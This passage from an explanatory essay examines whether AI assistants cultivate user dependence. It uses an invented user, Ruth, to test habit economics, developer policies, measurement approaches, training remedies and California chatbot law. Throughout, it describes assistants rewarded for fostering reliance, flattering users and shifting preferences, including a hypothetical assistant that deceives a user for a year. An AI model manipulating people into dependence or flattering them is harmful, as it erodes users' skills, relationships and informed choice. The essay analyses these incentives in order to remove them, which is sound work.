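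Much the same defence applies to Ruth. The assistant saves her hours of drafting, which she can spend on the charity's work. She stopped checking its answers because she rarely found a mistake. If she found the assistant more consoling than she expected, as many people did in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, she learned something true and acted on it. Farquhar and colleagues reasoned similarly when they left their recommender free to earn its readers' loyalty.

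Some economists would go further and deny that Ruth's preferences have changed at all.

### Fixed tastes and a stock of past use

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. One of their examples is a man who wants more good music the more of it he hears. On their account, he always wanted the same thing, "music appreciation", which he produces from his time and his skill as a listener. Listening builds this skill, which they call "consumption capital", so each hour yields more appreciation than before. They explain his growing demand for music by this effective fall in the price of appreciation, whereas the usual explanation is that his taste for music has grown.

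Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed this idea into a model of habits. A person's satisfaction depends on how much of something she uses now and on her stock of past use, which in the simplest case changes like this:

change in stock = current use − δ × stock

Here δ is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. The rule that turns use and stock into satisfaction never changes.

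This could explain Ruth's evenings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values an evening's conversation with the assistant at 2 + 0.1 × stock, and an evening on the phone to a friend at 5. In January her stock is 0, so the assistant is worth 2 and she rings the friend. By autumn, months of letters and plans have raised her stock to 40. The same formula now gives the assistant a value of 6, so she talks to it instead.

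Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if using more of it now leads her to use more later. Their definition covers work, religion and other people as well as drugs. In their model it holds when:

(σ + 2δ) × α_cs > −α_ss

α_cs measures how much past use adds to the value of using the good now, and −α_ss measures how quickly a growing stock becomes less beneficial or more harmful. σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. A habit therefore forms more easily when past use makes present use much more rewarding and when the person gives little weight to the habit's later harms.

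The model also applies to Ruth's separation, since Becker and Murphy name divorce among the events that can start an addiction. They show how a temporary strain can build enough stock to leave a lasting habit. They accept that many addicts are unhappy, but argue that people often become addicted *because* they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier without the addictive good. On this view, a developer who cut off Ruth's evening conversations for her own sake would make her worse off.

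Even her failure to check has a defence. Stigler and Becker point out that making a decision takes time and information, so habit is often more efficient than a fresh choice. They work out how often a shopper should compare suppliers:

purchases between searches = √(2C / δp)

In this formula, C is the cost of a search, p is the price of the good, and δ is now the rate at which the shopper's price rises after each search. Suppose Ruth needs two hours to compare assistants. A task takes her half an hour with her current one, and that time grows by 1% with each task as her assistant falls behind the best available. She should then compare assistants about once every 28 tasks, and it is sensible for her to keep using the same one in between.

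### Where this defence falls short

These conclusions depend on people foreseeing what a habit will do to them. Stigler and Becker argue that a heroin user is better off with access to the drug, but only if he "accurately anticipated" the consequences. There is some evidence that people with habits do look ahead. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, which uses a national health survey of American adults, found that smoking was addictive but that smokers did not behave as though only the present mattered.

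People who look ahead can still forecast badly, however. Smokers could see what had happened to older smokers, but nobody has yet used a modern AI assistant for twenty years. Ruth has the same difficulty when she looks for a better assistant. If the time per task were growing by 4%, she should compare assistants every 14 tasks instead of every 28, but she can learn the true rate only by comparing them. Unlike a shopper, who sees the price each time she pays, Ruth may not notice that the advice has got worse.

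People also resist their own habits, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that treats those habits as part of their plan. The philosopher Jon Elster criticised the rational account of addiction partly for this reason, since many addicts are torn and look for ways to restrain themselves. Becker and Murphy reply that a smoker who says he wants to quit but can't is like a single person who says he wants to marry but can't. In their view, he will do it once he finds a way to make the long-term benefits clearly outweigh the short-term drawbacks. That reading is possible, but it means that little an addict could say or do would count as evidence against the theory.

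A person can also choose sensibly while their options get worse. In the invented example, suppose Ruth's friend hears from her less and makes other plans, so an evening on the phone is now hurried and worth only 3. Ruth would then prefer the assistant at a stock of just 15, when it is worth 3.5. She is choosing correctly by her own unchanged rule, but her evenings used to be worth 5. Her choice shows that the assistant is better than her remaining options, but not whether relying on it helped to make those options worse.

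After a while Ruth might not even feel the loss. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster described adaptive preferences. Like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, people sometimes stop wanting what they can't have, without choosing to or noticing. If Ruth stops wanting long talks with her friend once they are hard to get, she has lost nothing she now wants. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want something else. Franklin and colleagues describe a similar distinction by Colburn, who objects to hidden causes of preference because they keep a person from correctly understanding why she wants what she wants. By his test, learning and deliberate self-improvement are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

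An economist could still describe the adaptation as one more kind of stock and keep Ruth's tastes fixed. Almost any change in behaviour can fit a stable preference if the economist adds the right variable, which makes the theory a poor way to show that reliance is harmless. Stigler and Becker argue that even advertising leads consumers to believe, correctly or not, that a product supplies more of what they want, without changing what they want. By that standard, an assistant could deceive Ruth for a year without changing her preferences. A developer who adopted the fixed-tastes view would therefore never find a preference change to worry about, and would have to look for harm in some other way.

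### What developers say they will accept

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can simply supply it. The case is different if the person has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

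Anthropic also wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. But it warns against paternalism and excessive caution as well. Users can adjust some of Claude's defaults. If Ruth said she only wanted to vent, for example, Claude could stop suggesting professional help, provided there were no signs of risk.

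According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its published rules for model behaviour include an intention to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". How this applies to Ruth depends mostly on the word "non-beneficial", because somebody has to decide which of her evenings benefited her. OpenAI also explains that the rules cover the model and not the whole product, which includes features such as memory, so they largely don't cover the record of past conversations that makes Ruth's assistant hard to replace.

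OpenAI defines emotional reliance more narrowly. Search Engine Journal reports that the term covers signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond by encouraging contact with other people and professional help. OpenAI's *Updating model spec with teen protections* adds that ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions. Under this definition, Ruth's bad night in December might count, but her fading ability to write letters would not.

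Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. The standards also leave the hardest judgement to the model. Claude has to guess, often from a single conversation, what Ruth would endorse if she reflected.

### Five tests on one user

Endorsement is only one of the tests that people have proposed or that follow from the research. Here are five of them applied to Ruth's evening conversations, with invented results.

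| Test | Ruth in December | Does her reliance pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Would she endorse it on reflection? | She thinks it over and is glad of the conversations | Yes |
| Would she choose it again after a break? | After two weeks away, she resumes on the first evening | Yes |
| Do wanting and liking agree? | She wants the conversations more than in autumn but enjoys them less | No |
| Could she leave at reasonable cost? | She could stop tomorrow, but two friends have drifted away | Partly |
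| Would it have grown under a system with no stake in it? | She would have talked to such a system two evenings a week instead of five | Partly |

Applying the test of endorsement respects Ruth's right to run her own life and distinguishes cases that look alike from outside. She may be happy to forget spreadsheet formulas but unhappy that she has stopped calling friends. Franklin and colleagues call such attitudes meta-preferences, meaning preferences about what one's preferences should be. They also describe preferences about how one's preferences are formed. Ruth might accept coming to prefer the assistant because it was helpful, but object if flattery had produced the same preference.

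But "on reflection" needs a definition. Philosophers and economists often define a person's true interests as what she would want with full information, no pressure and enough time to think. Franklin and colleagues point out that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel they know what they really want in the heat of the moment, not when they reflect calmly. And a faint wish to be a different sort of person should not automatically override a strong desire.

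More seriously, reliance may already have altered the judgement Ruth uses to endorse it. She judges her letters by standards she partly picked up from the assistant's drafts. If her preferences have adapted, she no longer misses what she gave up. Some of her reasons may have come from the assistant, and she might well ask it whether she relies on it too much. Her approval would then be partly a product of the reliance.

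Asking Ruth as she was in January instead doesn't solve this. She might have been horrified by the five evenings a week, but she didn't know how good the assistant would be or that her marriage was about to end. It would be better to ask her in January which kinds of change she would accept, since she could answer that without foreseeing the details. Later, she could also learn how her reliance came about and decide whether she still approves. But the most important fact is what the assistant's training rewarded, which users can rarely know.

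A break removes some of the assistant's influence before Ruth decides, but it has to be long enough. If her stock of past use fades by 20% a week, 64% of it remains after two weeks and about 11% after ten, so her quick return after two weeks is weak evidence. A miserable first few days would be weak evidence too, since Becker and Murphy expect ending a strong habit to hurt even when it is worth doing. The result may also depend on her circumstances during the break. Becker and Murphy note that most American soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam stopped after coming home, though many did not. If Ruth takes her break while her separation is still painful, the result may reflect that strain more than the assistant's influence. And if her friends have moved on, she might return to the assistant even after a long break because she has no one else.

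Comparing what Ruth wants with what she likes reveals something she missed in her own verdict, and Anthropic's remark about compulsion supports this comparison. But wanting something without liking it can be harmless. People want to go to the dentist without enjoying it, and Ruth may want to talk through a painful subject. A difference between wanting and liking also doesn't prove that her tastes have changed. In Stigler and Becker's account of heroin, each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce, so a user with fixed tastes can take more of the drug while getting less pleasure from it. A flattering assistant would also pass the wanting-liking test if Ruth both wanted and thoroughly enjoyed it.

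An outsider can more easily measure how difficult it is to leave an assistant, and this difficulty relates directly to the power that Emerson described. But leaving can be difficult for good reasons. A patient who leaves his doctor of twenty years loses a great deal, because she knows him well. It would help to distinguish difficulty that comes from the assistant's real value and difficulty that somebody has added. Franklin and colleagues discuss "sludge", which includes needless friction that makes a choice slow or complicated. An example would be a record of conversations that Ruth can't take to a rival assistant. Reliance isn't necessarily harmless when leaving is easy, though. Ruth could cancel in a minute and still never consider it, and a person whose skills have faded may discover how hard it is to leave only when she tries to work alone.

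The fifth test separates cultivated reliance from reliance that is a by-product of good help, so it is the most relevant to how developers train their systems. But it identifies the cause of the reliance and doesn't determine whether it is harmful. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people lose skills by relying on an AI that has no stake in anything. An exercise app might gain from every visit and still build a habit that its users are right to value.

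The test of what Ruth would lose by leaving and the comparison with a disinterested system don't depend on her opinion, so altered judgement can't distort them as easily as the other tests. For the same reason, a woman who understands her situation and likes it could fail both. If Ruth still endorsed her reliance after a long break, and could leave without losing much, there would be little left to object to. If she endorsed it but couldn't leave, her endorsement would deserve much less weight.

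### Why the baseline is hard to fix

To say that Ruth would have talked to a disinterested assistant two evenings a week, we would need to know how her year would have gone with that assistant. Any check on preference change needs the same kind of baseline, which is hard to find because people's preferences keep changing.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people's preferences change when no AI is trying to influence them. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive a kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to an identical pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. The researchers also fitted a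 model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, so some of the inconsistency seemed to come from changes in how people decided, not just from lapses in attention.

Suppose Ruth answers 100 questions about what she values in January and again in December, and each answer has a 15% chance of changing even without the assistant's influence. About 15 answers will differ, and anything from 8 to 22 would be normal. If the assistant's influence raised the expected number to 20, nobody could tell from her answers alone. But the difference between 15 and 20 would be clear in a comparison of a thousand users with a thousand people who don't have the assistant. A developer can therefore detect influence on a population without being able to tell whether Ruth was influenced. Choices about kidneys are unusually hard, so her wish for company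 may be steadier than the 15% rate implies, though a year also leaves much more time for change than two weeks.

A baseline also shouldn't treat every natural change as noise. Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to weigh fewer factors over time, while others seemed to vary at random. A person has a claim to be judged by her new view if she changed her mind after thinking, but not if she was merely tired. Choices alone rarely show which happened. The researchers ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, neither or some average, and conclude that it depends on why the preference changed. Farquhar and colleagues tried frozen preferences as one baseline, but freezing Ruth's as they stood in January would count her recovery from the separation as a departure from the baseline.

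Habits make the problem worse because small early differences can grow, as they do in Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill. In Becker and Murphy's model, use of a strongly addictive good either falls to zero or rises to a high level, depending on how much the person has used it before. They expect few people to keep using such a good lightly for long, and give cigarettes as an example. If evening conversations worked like this, a single bad week in October might decide whether Ruth ended the year talking to the assistant five evenings a week or not at all, even if the system had no incentive to influence her use. If half of a comparison group finished at five evenings and half at none, the average would be two and a half, and every user would appear to have departed from that baseline. A developer would learn more by comparing how many people ended up at each extreme.

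## How could the incentive be removed?

If the developer of Ruth's assistant wants it to have no reason to make her dependent, the developer could change what the assistant gains from her reliance, shorten the period over which it can gain, or limit how far it can influence her. Each remedy has drawbacks, and people who benefit from their reliance often bear some of them.

### Taking reliance out of the reward

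With a path-specific objective, the designer names parts of the world as delicate, and the score ignores any reward that comes from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues did not treat loyalty as delicate, but a designer could treat reliance that way. In the earlier example, plain help scored 10 and help that built reliance scored 12, because reliance brought Ruth back for two more conversations. If reliance is delicate, the score counts only the ten conversations she would have had under the baseline, each at its baseline value, so every way of helping scores 10.

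The assistant no longer gains by making Ruth dependent, but it loses nothing either, so the habit could survive if training favoured it for some other reason. Ordinary help could also keep increasing her reliance, as it does in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

This remedy also removes the incentive to win Ruth's loyalty with good service. A recommender rewarded only for return visits would then have little incentive left. But an assistant rewarded by a rating for each answer would still gain from better answers, because they raise the rating directly. The designer would need to remove only the part of the rating that comes from Ruth's habit of deferring. That requires estimating how she would have rated the same answer if she had relied on the assistant less, which can't be determined from her actual rating.

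### Shorter horizons and memory resets

Cultivating reliance costs an optimiser reward now and repays it later, so a developer could instead cut off the later reward. In Oberman's model, a reset returns the person's compliance to zero after a fixed number of rounds. Cultivation doesn't pay if the number of rounds between resets is no more than:

1 + ln(stopping level) / ln(discount factor)

The stopping level is the compliance at which the adviser would stop cultivating if there were no resets. In the worked example, it is 0.474 and the discount factor is 0.95, so the limit is about 15.6 rounds. Cultivation therefore benefits the adviser in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. If the adviser is more patient, sessions must be shorter to remove the incentive. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same formula gives a limit of 11 rounds.

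However, the model's reset erases the person's compliance, while a real developer can erase only the assistant's records. Ruth would still remember that the assistant's advice was usually right. Suppose a tenth of her added compliance survived each reset, and the assistant's reward still counted later sessions. With the example's numbers, the assistant would then gain slightly more from the first cultivating message in a 15-round session than the 0.1 it loses by sending it, so the incentive would return.

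Deleting records may also do little to reduce attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, it made little difference whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Deletion would make it easier for Ruth to switch to a rival, but she would have to explain the charity's affairs again in each session. Oberman accepts that memory and continuity do real good, and he notes that a reset doesn't restore lost ability, so Ruth would write no faster after one.

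A developer could keep the assistant's memory and shorten only the period over which training rewards it. Ruth would then keep the continuity, and the assistant would gain nothing in training from her later visits. But rewarding immediate approval can encourage flattery, as it seems to have done in the GPT-4o update, so the developer has to balance the incentive to flatter people against the incentive to make them dependent. Using long-term results only to choose between finished versions wouldn't fully avoid the problem, because that choice can also favour versions that encourage reliance.

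### A limit on influence

A developer might instead try to limit how much the assistant can influence Ruth, but checking each message won't achieve this. Oberman analyses a check that passes a message if it shifts the person's behaviour by no more than her current compliance. Every message passes, because someone who follows 30% of the advice can't change more than 30% of her behaviour in response. The check also allows more influence as her compliance grows.

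An effective cap has to come from outside the conversation. For example, Ruth's trustees could decide that she may consult the assistant about letters but must settle leases and staffing with a person. In the model, a cap keeps compliance below a fixed level whatever the adviser does. A cap that leaves room for even one cultivating message doesn't remove the incentive to cultivate reliance. With a cap of 20%, the adviser in the worked example would send about 22 such messages and then stop, because compliance could barely grow any further.

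The cap limits how much control the person can still lose. In the worked example, where she either does the hard task she values or the easy one, a cap of 20% means she can lose at most 20% of the value in each round. Oberman's general guarantee is much weaker. At a discount factor of 0.95, it is informative only if the cap is below 5%, because otherwise the bound is at least as large as the most she could lose.

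A cap also can't undo a decision that the adviser has already influenced. Suppose Ruth follows just 5% of the assistant's suggestions, and every working day it suggests that she give up the lease. If each suggestion has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that she has given it up is 51% after 14 working days and 95% after 60. A real person might settle on a refusal after the first few suggestions. But if she does give up the building, being free to ignore the assistant afterwards won't get it back. Oberman therefore argues for putting such limits in place when a system is first deployed.

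The cap restricts good advice as much as bad. If the assistant is right about the lease, the trustees' rule could cost the charity money. Oberman also points out that the people who enforce a cap use AI themselves. A trustee who asks her own assistant about the lease may weaken the limit without meaning to.

### A budget for changing preferences

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may shift what people want. At each time, they compare the preferences expected under the system with those expected under a baseline policy. The distance between them is the gap, and a policy is acceptable only if it satisfies two conditions:

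sum of the gaps over the whole period ≤ *B*

gap at each time ≤ δₘₐₓ

*B* is the total budget. Because it limits the sum of the gaps over time, a small shift that lasts all year can use as much of the budget as a large one that lasts a month. As written, δₘₐₓ limits only the size of the gap, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit the speed of change. A policy could open a gap of exactly δₘₐₓ in a single day and still pass. To limit speed, a developer would have to restrict how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

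The comparison also uses average preferences. If an assistant made half its users want more company from it and the other half want less, the average might not change. A developer would have to compare the whole spread of preferences to see the effect.

These limits protect people only if the user model predicts the gap correctly. In the earlier invented example, the true gap was 0.5 × reliance, while a model without reliance always predicted 0.05. Suppose Ruth's reliance rises in equal steps from 0.1 in February to 0.6 in December, and the developer sets *B* at 1 and δₘₐₓ at 0.1:

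| | Largest monthly gap | Sum over 11 months | Passes both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without reliance | 0.05 | 0.55 | Yes |
| True values | 0.30 | 1.93 | No |

Stricter limits wouldn't solve this. If the developer set δₘₐₓ below 0.05, the assistant would be ruled out from the first month, and at any higher value it would pass no matter how dependent Ruth became.

A model that included reliance correctly would show that Ruth exceeds the limit on preference change once her reliance passes 0.2. The limit would then also restrict her reliance, whether it came from flattery or good work. The assistant might have to become less useful to her to stay within the limit.

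If the assistant plans with a user model that includes reliance, it can predict that dependence will bring Ruth back. This more accurate model could make the problem worse unless the limits on preference change hold. A developer could reduce this risk by using the model only to audit the assistant, not to choose its actions.

Even with an accurate model, this constraint wouldn't cover every kind of reliance. If Ruth lost her writing skill but her preferences stayed the same, none of the budget would be used. Another of Kanwal and Tran's principles, empowerment under uncertainty, comes closer to covering that loss. When a system is unsure what a person wants, it should preserve her ability to shape her own future. Kanwal and Tran don't turn this principle into a precise constraint, but an assistant that followed it would have some reason to keep Ruth able to work without the assistant.

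### Measuring reliance

To include reliance in a user model, developers need to measure its parts. Huang and Vishnoi would measure skill and delegation through regular tests without AI and records of the tasks people hand over. Changes between measurements show how fast people forget and how quickly they respond when the AI outperforms them. A researcher can then estimate the boundary between the starting points that lead to full skill and those that lead to full reliance, and check whether people end up where the model predicts.

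Attachment and the feeling of dependence are harder to measure. Milton and colleagues asked 290 young adults questions from existing scales, several of which draw on clinical ideas of addiction. The 74 who said they felt dependent on AI still scored, overall, on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a four-point scale, and their median answer to a question about emotional dependence was 1 out of 5, the lowest possible.

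The scales may still be right despite this mismatch. A person can depend on a chatbot for work without craving it or thinking that she uses it too much, and a scale designed to detect addiction should give her a low score. But a developer who relied on such a scale could miss people who feel their skills are fading. How often people used chatbots was a better guide to whether they felt dependent, with a correlation of 0.53, while the length of their sessions did not differ significantly between the two groups. People may judge their dependence partly by how often they open the chatbot, though, which would explain some of that correlation.

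Researchers could learn more from a planned break than from a questionnaire. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing. In a similar trial, researchers could withdraw an assistant from some users for several weeks, at staggered times, and record how well they work, whom they turn to and whether their distress fades. If their work got worse at first and then recovered with practice, they had probably lost skill. If they still wanted the assistant's company after their skills and other relationships had recovered, their tastes might have changed.

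The most dependent users may be the least willing to join such a trial, so its results could understate the problem. The trial could also hurt someone who relies on the assistant during a crisis. Ruth might accept a week of writing her own letters, but the weeks after her separation would have been a bad time to remove her evening conversations.

Delayed ratings are easier to collect. A developer could ask Ruth in June how good the assistant's January advice was, after she has seen the results and tried the same work alone. Kanwal and Tran propose a similar method, which judges the whole course of events by what the person wants at the end. But by then, relying on the assistant may have changed the preferences Ruth uses to judge the advice. And if the developer used the delayed ratings as a training reward, the assistant would have five months to improve its rating by making her dependent.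 It would be safer to use the ratings as a check outside training.

### Assistance that preserves skill

Even if training gave the assistant no reason to build reliance, Ruth could lose skill by handing over work. Huang and Vishnoi model several ways to help people avoid this. In one, each delegated task carries a penalty, which might represent the person's self-control or friction in the product. In the paper's default case, the AI's error is 0.25, and someone who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of her tasks ends up fully reliant. Adding a penalty of 0.1 makes the AI about as attractive as an AI with a skill of 0.41. Her skill soon passes that level, so she delegates less and eventually reaches full skill.

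A better AI requires much more friction. If its skill is 0.8, its error is only 0.04, and adding friction of 0.1 doesn't stop a person with the same starting skill from becoming fully reliant, even if she delegates just 20% at first. The friction would have to be 0.21, more than five times the AI's own error, to make this AI no more attractive than the one in the default case. Customers would probably prefer a rival product without that friction.

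Huang and Vishnoi also consider people who cut back on delegation faster when their own work is better than the AI's. This leads more people to full skill, but it doesn't help the person in the default case. Her skill peaks at about 0.43, below the AI's 0.5, so she never sees her own work do better. Penalties for detected AI use could help her, since a 40% chance of detection has the same effect as the added cost of 0.1. A teacher might use this method, but the modelled penalty applies to all detected AI work, including work by a student who used the AI carefully and learned from it.

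The assistant could also give a different kind of help. It could explain Ruth's recurring spreadsheet error so that she can fix it herself, or ask for her own draft of a letter before offering comments. Explanations alone may not be enough if she still hands over every task. In the version of the model where people learn from the AI's output, someone who delegates everything ends with this level of skill:

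AI's skill × strength of learning / (strength of learning + strength of forgetting)

If the AI's skill is 0.5 and the user learns from it as strongly as she forgets, her skill ends at 0.25. If she learns four times as strongly, it reaches 0.4, still below the AI's. The AI might do more for her skill by asking for her own draft first, because she would still be practising. Shen and Tamkin's trial gives some support for help that keeps people thinking, since programmers who asked the AI conceptual questions still learned, though they chose to work that way rather than being assigned to it.

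This kind of help takes longer, and many users don't want it. Milton and colleagues found that people who felt dependent strongly agreed that they used chatbots to make life easier. One programmer in the study described pressure to move faster and saw little benefit in spending hours on a problem unaided. An assistant that insisted on teaching such people might get lower ratings, and training on immediate approval would then favour one that just did the work.

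A reasonable compromise is to protect only the skills Ruth needs to check the assistant's advice, judge what matters to her, and manage if she has to stop using it.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots". According to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026), operators must make certain disclosures to users and have safety protocols for suicide and self-harm. From 2027, they must also report annually on those protocols and on how often they refer users to crisis services. These duties mainly address deception and acute danger, so an operator could meet them while an adult like Ruth slowly became dependent.

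The law might cover Ruth's assistant, although it is not sold as a companion. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* quotes a definition that includes systems that give human-like responses and are "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The law excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but Ruth uses hers for comfort as well as letters. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and colleagues call the definition reasonably broad but want the law to cover general assistants clearly.

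The original law also required reminders every three hours telling minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Milton and colleagues suggest that such rules may target the wrong behavior, because feeling dependent was linked to how often people used a chatbot but not to how long each session lasted. A teenager who opened a chatbot twenty times a day for five minutes each time might never see the reminder.

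California has since tightened its rules for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of them, Senate Bill 1119, replaces the earlier law's requirements for minors with a new law, Adam's Law. A child's default settings must turn off lasting memory, with some exceptions from age 16, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day (National Law Review, 2026, *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*). Only a parent or guardian can change these settings.

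The defaults resemble Oberman's short sessions and resets. They limit a child's time with the chatbot and what the chatbot remembers, but they don't limit how readily the child follows its advice, so the child can return the next day just as trusting as before.

Adam's Law also addresses dependence directly by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging emotional dependence in children, praising them excessively or discouraging them from seeking help from an adult, according to Mondaq's *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* (2026). A child who suffers actual harm can sue, but emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", which the law doesn't define. A child who gradually sees less of their friends may find it hard to meet that standard or to show that the chatbot was the cause. The law also exempts certain educational and workplace chatbots,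 although people may have the most skill to lose at school and work.

China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since July 2026. Any rule that applies only to such services must define when a general assistant counts as one, because a user may come to treat the assistant as a confidant while using it for ordinary work.

Shi and colleagues want regulators to look at how people change over months of use, not just at single conversations. They propose telling users when they sign up that an assistant may change whom they turn to for support, and notifying them when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. These notices would be easy to add, but they may not do much. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, telling people about the bias didn't reduce its effect. Shi and colleagues also propose limiting what assistants remember between emotional conversations,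 and requiring independent audits of whether heavy users have less contact with other people. Those audits would have to account for the possibility that lonely people use assistants more.

The proposal to separate emotional support from engagement metrics, such as time spent and return visits, acts most directly on the incentive. If training no longer rewarded an assistant when Ruth came back in the evening, the assistant would have less incentive to make her want to come back. But if reliant users give higher ratings, a company that stopped rewarding visits could still create the same incentive by training on approval over several months. To enforce such a rule, regulators would therefore need to know everything that training rewards and over what length of time.
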